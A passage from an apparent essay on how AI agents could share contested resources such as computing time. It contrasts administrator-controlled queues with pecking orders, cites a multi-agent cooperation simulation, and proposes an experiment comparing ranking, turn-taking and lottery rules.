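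But someone already controls many of the things AI agents compete for. A cloud provider decides which program gets the next hour of computing, and it can refuse an agent that tries to go out of turn, however strong it is. Software has long used queues and locks to control access to shared machines and files. These controls, which hens lack, remove the main reason to let the stronger agent go first.

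Agents without an administrator might find other ways to avoid conflict. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which language-model agents at first competed as if one side's gain were always the other's loss, then gradually learned to cooperate and formed a social contract. The simulation did not compare this contract with a ranking. A direct comparison would have the same agents compete for the same prizes under each of three rules (a ranking, turn-taking and a lottery) and replace some agents with stronger versions partway through. It would measure how many fights each rule prevented, what the weakest agents received, and how long each rule kept working after the replacement.
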